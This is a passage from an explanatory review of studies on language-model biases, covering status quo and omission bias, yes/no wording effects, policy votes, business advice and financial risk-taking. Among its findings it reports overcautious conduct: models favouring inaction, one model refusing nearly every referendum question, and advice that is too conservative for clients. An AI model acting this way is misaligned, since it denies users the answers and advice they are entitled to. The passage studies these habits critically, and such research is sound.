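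The experiment is good evidence that values can influence a number that a model is supposed to choose as representative. However, the prompts supplied those values. The evidence that models apply their own ideals to everyday questions comes from the 500-concept test and is weaker.

### Which kind of typical?

If "typical" means most common in text, the models' favourite answers were usually not typical. In Parikh's census, the modal answer was the most frequent recorded word in only 14 of 96 categories. When the models could pick any word, their favourite was "serendipity", which ranked 113th in frequency among the 122 words they gave.

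Word frequency has some influence. Within a category, models tended to give common words more often than rare ones, with an average rank correlation of 0.30. But the modal answer was no more dominant in categories where it was a common word (correlation 0.08). Parikh concludes that frequency helps to make a word available, but that something else determines which word becomes the modal answer. That other factor could still be how often writers use a word as an example of its category.

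"Best example" describes the census answers more accurately than "average" or "ideal", because a list of trees has no mean and oak is not obviously a better tree than maple. But the models' best examples often differed from people's.

An ideal can nevertheless affect what counts as a good example. Sivaprasad and colleagues had GPT-4 rate descriptions of teachers, hospitals, holidays and other things from 0 to 7. It gave an exceptionally inspiring teacher 1 for being average, 7 for being ideal and 6.7 for being a good example of a teacher. Across the eight categories, 39 of 46 ratings for being a good example differed from the rating for being average in the direction of the ideal. The effect was smaller for some descriptions, such as a luxurious hospital with a spa, which scored 0.5 as average and 7 as ideal but only 3.5 as an example. One of the three questions used to produce the example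 scores asked about a "good example", which may have prompted a value judgement. However, the teacher still scored 6.5 when the question was about a "prototypical example".

The evidence best supports a drift toward the best example in one-word answers, and toward an ideal when the prompt states one. It does not support a general drift toward the mean. Models can report the mean accurately and then pick a different number. A model's most frequent answer is by definition central among its answers, but it need not be the most common choice among people.

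These meanings also lead to different answers to the savings question. The most common choice among savers might be an ordinary bank account, while many advisers think savers ought to choose an index fund. A model that recommends the fund is closer to an ideal than to average behaviour. That is not a fault when somebody wants advice, but it would be an error if a researcher had asked what savers actually do.

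## Do models favour the status quo or the fashionable option?

Advice about a decision can be conventional in two ways. It can favour the option already in place or the one that respectable people currently recommend, and these often differ.

### The "correct answer" effect

Park and colleagues tried to repeat 14 psychology studies with GPT-3.5, but they could not analyse six of them because the model's answers to nuanced questions barely varied. This lack of variation is called the "correct answer" effect.

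In one follow-up, a "correct answer" stayed the same when the researchers changed the demographic details given before the question. In another, most of the "correct answers" stayed the same when the order of the options changed. The political label switched with the order, but the runs that chose "conservative" and those that chose "liberal" both gave right-leaning answers to a questionnaire about moral values. The label therefore reflected the option's place in the list rather than a political view.

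Later models still narrow the range of opinion, though in other ways. *How Large Language Models Systematically Misrepresent American Climate Opinions*, a 2025 paper, found that models predicting survey answers overstated climate concern among the less concerned groups and understated it among the more concerned ones. Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, gave 66 models a questionnaire that Swiss politicians had answered before an election. All 66 fell in one narrow region to the left of the parliament's centre. On a scale where 100% means identical answers, leading models from 19 families scored 92.3% for agreement with one another, compared with 88.6% for politicians from the same party.

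### Existing policies and new ones

Wynes, Shah and Milardović (2026) tested whether chatbots favour a policy because it is already in place. In one of their prompts, described in ScholarPeer's *Chatbots Lean Toward the Status Quo* (2026), a political staffer asks whether wind turbines should pause during bird migration, which would reduce their emissions savings by 1%. The chatbot advised against it. When the prompt presented the pause as an existing policy and the staffer asked about repealing it, the same chatbot advised keeping it.

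The experiment used 24 base dilemmas, which combined four topics (animal welfare, biodiversity, consumer freedoms and equality) with three user roles and two phrasings. The researchers set the size of the trade-off in each dilemma to every whole percentage from 1 to 100, and presented each version once as a new plan and once as an existing one. This made 4,800 prompts per model and 28,800 replies from six models. Another AI model sorted the replies into "proceed", "backtrack" and "unclear", and one of the researchers checked a sample by hand.

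The chatbots advised going ahead in about 70% of cases when the plan already existed and in about 34% when it was new. Differences between chatbots accounted for only 6.2% of the variation, and two newer models from 2026 showed the same pattern.

The study also reports an odds ratio of 7.5, which is larger than these percentages imply. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, so the ratio from the pooled figures is

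$$\frac{0.70/0.30}{0.34/0.66}\approx 4.5$$

The most likely reason for the difference is that the researchers estimated the effect within comparable cases, such as the same dilemma put to the same chatbot, rather than from the pooled percentages. This can raise the ratio, as an invented example with two equally common dilemmas shows.

| Dilemma | Go-ahead when new | Go-ahead when existing | Odds ratio |
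|---|---|---|---|
| Small sacrifice | 57% | 91% | about 7.5 |
| Large sacrifice | 11% | 48% | about 7.5 |
| Both pooled | 34% | about 70% | about 4.5 |

Existing status multiplies the odds by about 7.5 in each dilemma, but pooling an easy dilemma with a hard one moves the percentages towards the middle and shrinks the ratio. Both figures are correct, the larger for a particular dilemma and the smaller for the whole collection. Different handling of the unclear replies could also contribute to the gap.

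Chatbots supported existing plans about twice as often as new ones, as the University of Waterloo's *AI chatbots hesitant to recommend change* (2026) reports. DeWeerdt (2026), in *How AI chatbots may be talking people out of climate action*, says that models were "7.5 times more likely" to advise staying the course than changing, but this treats an odds ratio as a ratio of probabilities. The chatbots supported new plans 34% of the time, and 7.5 times that would be 255%, which is impossible.

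Even a twofold difference may be rational. If a policy already exists, somebody has probably examined it and people have adapted to it, so repealing it causes disruption that declining to adopt it does not. Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, removed these reasons to favour the status quo. The prompts described 32 everyday decisions and specified that the "status quo" label had been assigned at random and that switching cost nothing. The model then estimated the probability that one option was better for the person.

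None of the preregistered tests, which covered models such as GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, confirmed that the label "existing" or a preselected default affected the models' probability estimates. Advice from somebody who had reviewed the person's circumstances moved the estimates by more than five percentage points. Jhang warns that failing to confirm an effect doesn't rule one out, and estimating a probability is different from recommending a policy. Still, the result suggests that models may respond more to what "existing" usually implies than to the word itself.

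Earlier experiments found biases in opposite directions. In *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents* (2023), 24 simulated people chose among four ways of dividing a safety budget, and the researchers presented each division in turn as the current one. Every model favoured whichever division was presented as current, though GPT-4o did so less. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) used a similar method with two options, switching which one was labelled as current so that a real preference for either would cancel out. According to Jhang, the models tested in that paper preferred change on average.

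People also favour what already exists. In *Status Quo Bias Impedes Active Travel Policy* (2023), a large representative sample evaluated a town layout designed for walking and cycling. Those who read that the layout was planned rated it lower than those who read that it was already in place. This difference was larger than the effect of being a cyclist or a regular driver. The gap between 70% and 34% therefore does not prove that chatbots are more attached to existing policies than people are.

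Wynes and colleagues found less status quo bias in chatbots' everyday advice than in their answers to policy dilemmas. About 40% of recommended recipes were vegetarian or vegan and 21% of heating recommendations were heat pumps, and the researchers saw no strong sign of the bias in either. But only the policy dilemmas isolated the effect of an option being the status quo, so these results don't establish that the bias is confined to policy. The chatbots did recommend electric cars more often to users whose old car was electric. The researchers call this result tentative, and the recommendation could also be sensible, because such a user probably has a charger at home.

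Chatbots suggested electric cars more often to a user in Norway than to one in Canada, but in both countries less often than buyers were already choosing them. This could happen even if the models have no bias towards the status quo. If sales are rising quickly, a model trained mostly on older text will recommend what was typical a few years ago.

A preference for the status quo is a fault in some decisions but not in others. Wynes thinks it might be useful for proven medical advice but harmful for the climate, where the status quo means high emissions. *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers* similarly argues that one way to decide whether to keep any cognitive bias is to see how well it works in practice.

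### Doing nothing and saying "no"

Omission bias is the tendency to judge harm caused by acting more severely than equal harm caused by not acting. It often looks like status quo bias, since doing nothing usually leaves things as they are, but *CogBias* (2026) cites human experiments that separated the two. Preserving the status quo can require action, for example when a company is about to close a hospital and someone wants to keep it open.

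In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) compared people with GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1. In the first of four studies, the models and 285 Americans responded to 13 moral dilemmas, such as whether to report wrongdoing at work. Dolan (2025) reports in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* that the models endorsed inaction more often than people did, whether or not acting would break a moral rule.

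A second study reworded the dilemmas so that the same decision sometimes required a "yes" and sometimes a "no". All the models except GPT-4o leaned towards "no", which people did not, so rewording a question could reverse the models' advice. A third study used everyday dilemmas from an online forum, and the models again showed both biases while people showed neither.

The last study compared versions of Llama 3.1. The chatbot version had both biases, but the base model and a version fine-tuned on data from psychology experiments did not. This is evidence that post-training introduced the biases, at least in Llama. The evidence would be stronger if the base model gave sensible answers, because a model that answers dilemmas nearly at random would show no bias either.

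In *OMIT the Action*, Lee, Song and colleagues (2026) asked models about each situation twice, to separate a preference for inaction from a preference for an outcome. In one example, a friend could end the suffering of a badly injured deer by killing it. One version asked whether to tell the friend to go ahead. The other asked whether to stop the friend when he was about to kill the deer. A model that favours the deer's death should answer "yes" and then "no". Answering "no" both times means choosing inaction whether the deer lives or dies.

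| Model | Inaction both times | Action both times | Same outcome both times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 55% | 1% | 44% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 30% | 5% | 66% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49% | 5% | 46% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 11% | 5% | 84% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 27% | 8% | 64% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 17% | 1% | 82% |
| GPT-4o mini | 45% | 2% | 53% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 6% | 23% | 71% |

In all three families with two sizes, the larger model was less likely to choose inaction both times. Gemini 2.0 Flash had the opposite bias and more often chose action both times. The table overstates how common the problem is in moral questions generally, because the researchers kept only the 218 situations in which simulated followers of different moral philosophies disagreed about the outcome. The omission rate averaged about 30% in these situations, compared with about 17% in a random selection from all 657.

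In this test, the answer "no" always means inaction, so a model that tends to answer "no" whatever the question would appear to have an omission bias even if it had no preference for inaction.

Such a habit does exist. Huang, Lu and Cai (2026), in *Same Judgment, Different Yes*, collected 1.1 million replies from eight recent models about up to 105 short stories in six languages. They asked about each story in opposite ways, such as "Was what Finn did wrong?" and "Was what Finn did right?" If q_wrong is the share of clear answers that judge the act to be wrong when the question uses "wrong", and q_right is the share that judge it to be wrong when the question uses "right", the bias from wording is

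$$b=\frac{q_{\text{wrong}}-q_{\text{right}}}{2}$$

A model unaffected by the wording has a b of zero. A model that tends to answer "no" has a negative b, because answering "no" to "wrong?" approves of the act, while answering "no" to "right?" condemns it. For plain yes/no questions, b was negative for every model in every language and averaged −0.11, which means that asking "right?" instead of "wrong?" raised the share of answers condemning the act by about 22 percentage points.

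The models' underlying judgements were more stable than their choice between "yes" and "no". Averaged over the two wordings, a model's judgements of the stories were much the same whether it answered in a free sentence or chose a letter for a stated position, with a typical correlation of 0.92.

Negative questions cause a further problem because "yes" can mean different things in different languages. A Japanese speaker who answers "hai" (yes) to "Do you not agree?" may mean "That's right, I don't agree." When a fixed rule was used to score the opening "yes" or "no", the result contradicted the rest of the model's sentence 31% of the time after negative questions, compared with 3% after plain questions. Counting only the first word could therefore make a difference in how people use "yes" look like a difference in values between languages.

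Multiple-choice questions have similar problems. Huang, Lu and Cai found that models slightly preferred the option listed second and the option containing the word used in the question. In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) found that changing the labels from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" altered models' moral judgements. They concluded that earlier findings about those judgements could not be upheld.

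A habit of saying "no" could also explain some of the status quo bias in climate advice. In the wind turbine example, the chatbot effectively said "no" both to introducing the pause and to repealing it. But the habit can't explain the bias when a prompt asks whether to continue with an existing plan, because answering "yes" keeps the plan. A fair test would ask both questions equally often about new and existing plans and report the results separately.

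### Votes on real policies

Barmettler gave nine leading models the official summaries of 48 national referendums held in Switzerland between 2021 and 2026, and told them to answer only yes or no. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused nearly every time, which left eight models.

On the election questionnaire, these models had agreed more with the left-wing Social Democrats than with the centrist Die Mitte, by 4 percentage points, but on the referendums they agreed more with Die Mitte, by 22 points. A model's position on the questionnaire did not predict which side it took in the referendums. The size of the shift is uncertain because the questionnaire allowed four answers and the referendums only two, but Barmettler notes that the change of direction doesn't depend on this difference.

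The models were therefore conventional in two ways. Their general principles resembled the views of the centre-left, while their choices on specific proposals resembled those of the political centre and, for some models, the majority of voters. GPT-5.4 agreed with the popular result in 98% of the votes, and in 92% of those where the winning side got no more than 55%. A moderate outlook alone would be unlikely to match close votes so often. Its training data probably included many of the results, so some of its apparent centrism may reflect memorised results.

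Two models rejected most of the 48 proposals, with Grok 4.20 voting yes on 3 and Mistral Large on 8. Grok rejected 91% of the proposals that progressives supported and 94% of those that conservatives supported, so its votes don't reflect a left-wing or right-wing preference. Barmettler attributes them to an aversion to change. But a habit of answering "Nein" would produce the same votes, because rejecting a proposal normally leaves the law as it is.

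The other six models did not differ significantly from an even split between yes and no. This counts against a strong general aversion to new policies, but it doesn't contradict the climate study. A model might accept half of all new proposals and still favour the same proposals more if they were already law. Barmettler did not present existing laws for comparison.

### Judging what is reasonable

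Courts often have to decide whether someone behaved reasonably, for example whether a shop took too long to clean up a spill. No rule sets a number of minutes, so the answer depends on judgement. In earlier research, Tobia found that people's idea of a reasonable amount usually lies between what they think is average and what they think is ideal, much like the idea of "normal" that Bear and Knobe studied.

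Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco (2026), in *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, put 25 such questions to 500 people and 26 models. They asked, for instance, how many hours' notice a landlord should give before entering a home, and how long the police can track a suspect's car without a warrant. They asked half of the people what amount would be reasonable and the other half what amount would be ideal. They asked the models only for the reasonable amount, 20 times per question.

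Most of the models' answers fell within the range of people's, so the models broadly shared the public's idea of what is reasonable. But the models' answers varied less than people's, and the models sometimes treated a flexible standard as a fixed rule. The researchers removed extreme answers from both groups. They expected this to narrow the human answers in particular, so it is unlikely to have created the difference in variation. However, they told the models to give a number without reasoning, which may have encouraged stock answers.

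The models' answers also tended to favour governments and companies more than people's did, and were closer to those of white, male, older and more educated participants. This suggests another kind of conventionality, in which models' answers lean towards established institutions and the views of groups that have traditionally had more influence over the law. The researchers call these results suggestive and say more systematic work must confirm or reject them. A juror or tenant could get an ordinary answer from a model that still leaves out much of the disagreement among ordinary people.

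### Fashionable business advice

The clearest evidence that models favour fashionable options comes from business strategy. Romasanta, Thomas and Levina (2026) asked seven models, including GPT-5, Claude, Gemini and Grok, to choose between opposing strategies. One choice was between long-term and short-term growth. Another was between using technology to help workers do their jobs and using it to automate those jobs. They ran about 15,000 simulations, according to Rogelberg (2026) in *Meet 'trendslop,' the new, AI-fueled scourge of workplace consultants everywhere*.

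Levina, in *Researchers Asked LLMs for Strategic Advice. They Got "Trendslop" in Return*, says that models chose the same fashionable strategies "almost uniformly", such as augmenting workers or planning for the long term. The researchers had expected the recommendations to vary with the details of each case. The models tended to treat commoditisation, or competing with a standard product that customers choose mainly on price, as outdated. The fashionable alternative is differentiation, or offering something distinctive. In many cases, neither rewording the question nor asking for the pros and cons changed the models' preference much.

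A strategy that models favour may, like an index fund, be the best default for most companies. The small effect of context is more serious, because a maker of cheap standard parts and a luxury brand should not get the same advice. To show that the advice was bad as well as uniform, researchers would need cases where experts had agreed beforehand that the unfashionable option was right.

The wording of the options may have influenced the models' choices. "Augment" sounds kinder than "automate", and few managers would describe their own plan as "commoditisation". The researchers argue that models learn such positive and negative associations from their training text. If so, the models may be favouring the more positive label rather than the strategy it describes. Describing each option by what the company would do, without these labels, would help to separate the effect of the wording from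 a preference for the strategy.

It is also unclear whether human advisers would do better. Levina compares the models to "a freshly minted MBA or junior consultant", which implies that some people give the same fashionable advice. But a company can hire a consultant with unusual views, whereas it would usually get the same recommendation if it switched to another of these models.

### Established or approved of?

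Models favour differentiation and augmentation regardless of the company, even when it competes on price or is already automating jobs. A simple preference for the status quo can't explain this, though the popularity of these ideas might. But presenting a climate policy as new halves models' support for it, which we would not expect if they simply preferred whatever sounds good.

One way to reconcile the findings is that models usually favour the option people approve of more, and favour the status quo when people approve of both about equally. Protecting birds and cutting emissions are both respectable aims, so neither side of the wind turbine dilemma is obviously the fashionable one, and models can favour whichever policy is already in place. In the strategy questions, one option sounded better than the other, so the status quo would matter less.

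The moral experiments offer some support for this explanation. Besides the dilemmas, Cheung and colleagues gave models and people nine problems in which self-interest conflicted with the good of a group. The models were more willing than people to make sacrifices, such as donating money or helping a competitor. Most people would praise these choices, and a general preference for doing nothing can't explain them because they require action.

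The advice about cars doesn't fit as well. Electric cars have a good reputation among people who care about the climate, yet the chatbots recommended them less often than people were buying them. Chatbots also seem cautious when asked for climate solutions in general. According to The Daily Climate's *AI-generated climate solutions tend to favor small policy changes over bold action*, they favour incremental measures and emphasise the responsibility of governments more than that of businesses and investors.

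Another possibility is that models choose whatever is easiest to defend. Keeping a policy, refusing to cause harm and helping workers instead of replacing them are all hard to criticise. But this explanation could fit almost any result unless somebody measures how defensible each option is before asking the models.

A better experiment would vary both how much people approve of an option and whether it is already in place. People would rate their approval of each option, and researchers would present every option as the current plan in half of the prompts and as a proposal in the other half. Models should recommend abandoning an unpopular current plan if approval matters more, and keeping it if existing status matters more.

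## Are models too cautious about risky investments?

Investment advice is a good test of whether models prefer safe options, because researchers can measure how risky a portfolio is without judging how respectable it sounds. Whether models seem too cautious depends on what they are compared with. Most models recommend safer portfolios than private bankers do. But if people followed the models' advice, almost everybody would invest in the stock market, and models asked to pick individual companies take large risks.

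### What counts as caution

Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2025), in *AI as Decision-Maker*, gave 50 models a standard task from experimental economics. The models chose among six options, each of which pays one of two amounts with equal probability.

| Option | Low payoff | High payoff | Average | Value to one kind of cautious person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 28 | 28 | 28 | 28.0 |
| B | 24 | 36 | 30 | 29.4 |
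| C | 20 | 44 | 32 | 29.7 |
| D | 16 | 52 | 34 | 28.8 |
| E | 12 | 60 | 36 | 26.8 |
| F | 2 | 70 | 36 | 11.8 |

Someone who cares only about the average payoff will choose E or F. Choosing any other option means accepting a lower average for a smaller spread, which economists call risk aversion. The last column applies to a person whose satisfaction rises with the logarithm of the payoff. They value a coin toss between x and y as much as a certain payment of √(xy), so they prefer C to E even though E pays 4 more on average. This preference is not a mistake, so a recommendation is "too cautious" only if it is safer than the client's own preferences and circumstances justify.

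Two other habits can look like caution. One is choosing familiar assets, which aren't always safe. A portfolio of a few famous technology companies, for example, is very risky. The other is ignoring differences between clients. Suppose an adviser recommends portfolios 2, 4 and 6 to three clients, where higher numbers mean more risk. A model that recommends 1, 3 and 5 is more cautious than the adviser. A model that recommends 4 to all three recommends the same risk on average, but its advice is too risky for the first client and too safe for the third.

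### Models and professional advisers

*Financial advice behavior* (Baeckström and Matkovskyy, 2025) compared models with 190 advisers from private banks in Western Europe. In late 2019 and early 2020, the advisers read descriptions of the same ten fictional clients, including details such as age, wealth, income and investment experience. They recommended one of seven portfolios to each client, from 1 (safest) to 7 (riskiest). The researchers later gave the same task to GPT-4o and Gemini 2 Flash-Lite, 190 times per client. One version of the prompt described only the client. The other also described one of the 190 advisers, including that adviser's own investments.

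| Who recommended | Average portfolio | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Professional advisers | 3.68 | 1.58 |
| Students | 3.42 | 1.79 |
| GPT-4o, client only | 3.50 | 1.31 |
| GPT-4o, with adviser's profile | 2.81 | 1.24 |
| Gemini, client only | 2.53 | 1.02 |
| Gemini, with adviser's profile | 3.02 | 1.14 |

GPT-4o and Gemini were both more cautious than the advisers, but by very different amounts. When given only the client's details, GPT-4o was closer to the advisers than the students were. Adding an adviser's profile lowered GPT-4o's average recommendation by 0.69, despite an instruction to disregard any bias from that background. The same addition raised Gemini's average by 0.49. If each model had a fixed level of caution, an irrelevant profile should not have changed its recommendations this much.

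The models also seemed to adjust less to the client than the advisers did. The researchers estimate that when an adviser's recommendation rose by one portfolio, GPT-4o's rose by about 0.55 and Gemini's by less than 0.4. However, advisers disagree about the same client, which adds variation unrelated to the client's needs. The statistical method allows for this noise, but the estimate depends on how much noise the researchers assume in the advisers' and the models' recommendations. A simpler test would compare the average adviser recommendation with the average model recommendation for each client.

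The models may have chosen safer portfolios because they saw the clients as less willing to take risks than the advisers judged them to be. On a five-point scale, the models rated the clients' willingness at 2.6 to 2.8 on average, while the advisers' ratings averaged 3.15. But the models tended to give higher ratings to clients whom the advisers rated lower. The paper's notes mention reversed scales. If the models used the scale backwards, an average of 2.6 would mean 3.4, and they would have considered the clients more willing than the advisers did. These ratings are therefore weak evidence about why the portfolios were safer.

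The version published in the *Journal of Corporate Finance* covers nine models. According to King's College London's *AI investment advice may sacrifice returns without reducing risk* (2026), most of them chose safer portfolios than the advisers and responded less to differences between clients. But some newer models recommended more risk than the advisers, and one configuration of GPT-5.2 nearly matched the advisers' overall distribution of recommendations. Caution is therefore common among the models tested, but it varies too much to be a general property of language models.

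The advisers' recommendations partly reflected their own taste for risk, so they are not a perfect standard either. In the working paper, an adviser whose own investments were one standard deviation riskier than average had 31% higher odds of recommending portfolio 6 or 7, and 49% higher odds of recommending portfolio 7. If a model recommends less risk than such an adviser, its recommendation may be closer to what the client needs.

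### What the caution costs

Under the average human recommendation, £100,000 would grow to about £230,700 in 20 years. Under the most conservative AI configuration, it would grow to about £189,100, which is 18% less. The annual returns behind these figures are

$$\left(\frac{230{,}700}{100{,}000}\right)^{1/20}-1\approx 4.27\%\qquad\text{and}\qquad\left(\frac{189{,}100}{100{,}000}\right)^{1/20}-1\approx 3.24\%$$

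The gap is about 1.03 percentage points a year, so an adviser who charges more than that leaves the client with less than the most cautious model would. With a typical fee of 1%, the total under the human adviser falls to around £190,300, only £1,200 more than under the model.

The cautious portfolio is still unsuitable, even though the fee makes the two totals almost equal. A client who held the advisers' recommended portfolios without paying the fee would keep the full £230,700, and one who used the GPT-5.2 configuration that matched the advisers' distribution would come close to this on average. On these figures, a client can avoid the cost of excessive caution by choosing a different model.

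King's College London also reports that the extra caution did little to reduce long-term volatility, meaning how much returns vary. If so, the cautious clients gave up returns for almost no reduction in volatility. This conclusion depends on the forecasts for the seven portfolios. In the working paper, moving to the next safer portfolio lowers the expected ten-year return by about 1.07 percentage points a year, but lowers volatility by only 0.35 points. The one-year forecasts even make the safer portfolios more volatile than the riskier ones. The calculation also leaves out correlations between assets, which probably understates the risk of portfolios that contain many kinds of shares, because these often fall together. With more realistic forecasts, the models' caution would probably reduce risk by more than these figures imply.

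### Following the advice for a lifetime

Models look less cautious when compared with ordinary savers. In *AI Financial Advice*, Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026) asked 1,000 American adults to describe their finances to a chatbot and request advice on spending and investing. They then simulated people who followed GPT-5.2's advice throughout their lives. At each age, they took a prompt from a respondent in a similar position, replaced its figures with the simulated person's income and savings, and sent it to the model. They then had the model convert its advice into amounts to spend, save and invest. The simulation applied a year of market returns, pay changes and possible job loss before the next request.

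More than 99% of the simulated people invested in the stock market, mostly through diversified funds. The proportion of their savings in shares fell after age 45, and almost everyone over 30 had a sizeable reserve. Individual shares, gold and cryptocurrency each received only a few per cent. Gemini 3 Flash gave similar results. Following this advice would have moved most respondents closer to what economic theory recommends.

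The advice was more cautious about spending than about investing. The simulated people spent too little of their savings in retirement and cut spending too sharply after losing a job, even when they had money available. The researchers attribute such results partly to simple rules for saving and withdrawal. Spending became steadier when the researchers replaced the respondents' prompts with an "academic" one that asked for regulated professional advice and mentioned portfolio theory.

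The model also usually let the mix of shares and bonds drift, even with that prompt. When shares rise faster than bonds, a portfolio becomes riskier unless the owner sells some shares. Each request started a new conversation, so the model wasn't sticking to its own earlier advice. It may have accepted the holdings described in the prompt, much as chatbots in the policy experiments tended to accept existing plans.

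The amount of risk the model recommended also depended on who wrote the prompt. It recommended a smaller proportion of shares in reply to prompts written by women or by people with low financial literacy. Average wealth at retirement was around 5% higher with prompts by men than by women. To find the cause, the researchers added randomly chosen statements such as "I am a man" to prompts that didn't reveal the writer's gender. About two-thirds of the gender difference in recommended shares came from what men and women had written, and one-third came from the model treating the same prompt differently depending on the stated gender. A model can therefore be too cautious for one group but not for another, which an average across groups would hide.

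These simulations assume that everyone follows the advice. *Generative AI and Retail Investment* (Baldinger, 2026) studied the trades of real American investors after their wealth management platform introduced an assistant based on ChatGPT and Gemini. Adopting the assistant increased their investment in index funds, relative to individual shares, by 7.6 percentage points. Their return loss, which is the expected return they missed at a given level of risk by not diversifying, fell by 0.43 percentage points on average and by 1.01 points among those with the least diversified portfolios.

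Baldinger compared investors who adopted the assistant at different times, which controls for market trends. Some people may have started using it because they were already planning to diversify, which would make the effect look larger than it is. Still, the shift is what we would expect if models favour the index fund in the savings question. Moving from one company's shares to a fund of many removes risk that investors are not paid to take, without giving up expected return as a move from shares to bonds would, so it is not risk aversion in the economist's sense.

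### When models choose risky portfolios

Models asked to choose individual shares can take considerable risks. According to a summary of *AI managed household portfolios*, models with no instructions about risk picked shares with an average beta of 1.6. Beta measures how strongly a share tends to move with the market, so these shares would typically fall by about 16% if the market fell by 10%. When the prompt restricted beta to between 0.9 and 1.1, the models kept choosing portfolios near the top of that range.

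The portfolios were also concentrated. ChatGPT 5.0 recommended about 20 assets and put 18–20% of the money into Nvidia, while Gemini's typical portfolio contained only four or five shares. The chosen companies had appeared in nearly ten times as many news articles as the average listed company. These choices are conventional in that they favour famous companies, but they aren't safe. Companies can attract news because their business is doing well, so the coverage may not be why the models chose them.

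"Biased echoes" (Hildebrand, Winder and Hartmann, *PLOS ONE*, June 2025) reports a second contrary result. It found that language models used for investment guidance reinforce investment biases and make private investors' portfolios riskier, according to the University of St.Gallen's *Be careful! Financial advice from AI comes with risks* (2025). The benchmark matters here too, because a portfolio can hold fewer shares than a private banker would recommend and still be riskier than a broad index fund.

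*Using Large Language Models for Financial Advice*, by Fieberg, Hornuf and colleagues, found more balanced advice. The researchers asked 32 models to suggest portfolios for 64 investors with different risk preferences, home countries and experience. The models generally took account of these differences, larger models more so than smaller ones. The portfolios' past performance was similar to that of professionally managed funds. Some results suggested home bias, a preference for investments from the client's own country. This would be a preference for the familiar rather than for safety, since home bias can leave an investor too exposed to one economy.

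This seems to conflict with the finding that models adjust too little to the client. One likely reason is that Fieberg and colleagues varied the investor's risk preference directly, while Baeckström and Matkovskyy's models had to infer it from details of the client's life. Models may be good at following a stated preference but worse at inferring one. If so, clients could reduce the problem by saying how much loss they would accept.

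These studies suggest that how cautious a model seems depends a great deal on the form of the request. A model choosing from a numbered list of portfolios often picks a fairly safe one. When it has to name companies, it comes up with well-known ones whose shares are often volatile.

### Does safety training reduce risk-taking?

Companies train assistants to be harmless, helpful and honest, which might also make them more cautious about money. Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2024) tested this in *How Ethical Should AI Be?*, first with 30 models and then by giving one small open model, Mistral 7B, extra training in these values. When asked directly about its attitude to risk, the original Mistral model mostly gave risk-neutral answers, but after training on all three values, 98% of its answers were risk-averse.

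The newer version of the research is stronger evidence because it covers 50 models and gives the extra training to five of them, including GPT-4o. The researchers ran five tests of risk-taking 100 times each on every model. One was the choice among six lotteries. In another, the options were a market fund with an average annual return of 9.08% and a standard deviation of 17.93%, and a government bond that returned 4.25% with very little variation.

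There is no single correct answer to that question. If the bond is treated as riskless, a textbook model of portfolio choice gives the proportion to put in the fund as

$$w=\frac{\mu-r}{\gamma\sigma^2}=\frac{0.0908-0.0425}{\gamma\times 0.1793^2}\approx\frac{1.5}{\gamma}$$

Here μ is the fund's average return, r is the bond's, σ is the fund's standard deviation, and γ measures the investor's risk aversion. An investor with a γ of 2 should put 75% in the fund, and one with a γ of 5 should put in 30%.

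Without extra training, the models differed greatly. When they rated their willingness to take risks from 0 to 10, their average ratings ranged from 0 to 8.11. Models that took more risk than others with $100 also tended to do so with $1,000 or $10,000, so the differences were not just noise. Models with higher safety ratings tended to be more cautious, but they may also have differed from the others in size, age or training data.

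The researchers designed the extra training to isolate the effect of values. It used 178 examples, each with a good and a bad reply to a user, such as a refusal to explain how to build a bomb and a set of instructions for building one. The researchers estimate that a 10% increase in a model's ethics score lowered its appetite for risk by 2–8%, so a model that would have bet $5 would bet between $4.60 and $4.90. Some models that had received all the training invested nothing, and telling a model to be risk-loving did not remove the effect.

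The researchers also had models read companies' conference calls and predict future investment. A moderate amount of this training sometimes improved the predictions, but too much made the models underestimate how much companies planned to invest. In the 2024 version, the average forecast score fell from 0.124 for the original Mistral model to 0.001 after training on all three values. A score that close to zero may mean the model had stopped making useful forecasts, rather than that it expected companies to cut back.

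The experiment shows that a small amount of training in ethical behaviour can increase caution, but the ethical content may not be the cause. In *When AI Knows but Still Chooses Wrong*, Zheng (2026) trained copies of GPT-4o mini on invented restaurant reviews that contained no financial or ethical lesson. A copy trained on positive reviews later chose a risky stock 51% of the time, compared with 42% for a copy trained on negative ones. Training on good or bad financial news had a larger effect (59% and 34%). Refusals of dangerous requests have a wary tone, and the tone alone might reduce risk-taking. Comparing them with equally wary examples unrelated to ethics would help to separate the effect of tone from that of ethical content.

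### The gap between beliefs and choices

Zheng's main experiment shows that a model can judge a risk well and still choose badly. Eight GPT models, from GPT-4o to GPT-5.4, repeatedly chose between a bond that always paid $3 and a stock that either paid $10 or lost $10. A good stock had a 75% chance of paying $10, and a bad one had a 25% chance. Each model made six choices about the same stock and saw the stock's result after every choice, so it could gradually work out whether the stock was good or bad.

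Before each choice, the model received a picture, such as a smiling athlete or a losing team, and described the memories it brought to mind. The model was told that the picture had nothing to do with the investment, but it chose the stock 16.8 percentage points more often after positive pictures than after negative ones. Its estimate of the probability that the stock was good barely changed and stayed close to the correct value.

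The correct value comes from Bayes' rule. If the stock has paid $10 in k of n rounds, the probability that it is good is

$$p=\frac{1}{1+3^{\,n-2k}}$$

A good stock earns $5 on average and a bad one loses $5, so the expected payoff is 10p − 5, where p is the probability that the stock is good. This is more than the bond's $3 only if p is above 80%. One gain and no losses gives a probability of 75%, and two gains and no losses gives 90%. A model that maximised its average payoff would therefore buy the stock only when gains outnumbered losses by at least two, which would be about 21% of the time over the six choices. The models bought it 46% of the time, so they took far more risk than the payoffs justified. A risk-averse investor would have bought the stock even less often than 21% of the time.

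The model stated a correct belief but did not choose accordingly, much as GPT-4o could describe a 70/30 split but not reproduce it when sampling. The picture seems to have had its effect through the text the model wrote about it, because that effect was no longer significant after Zheng accounted for how positive the text was.

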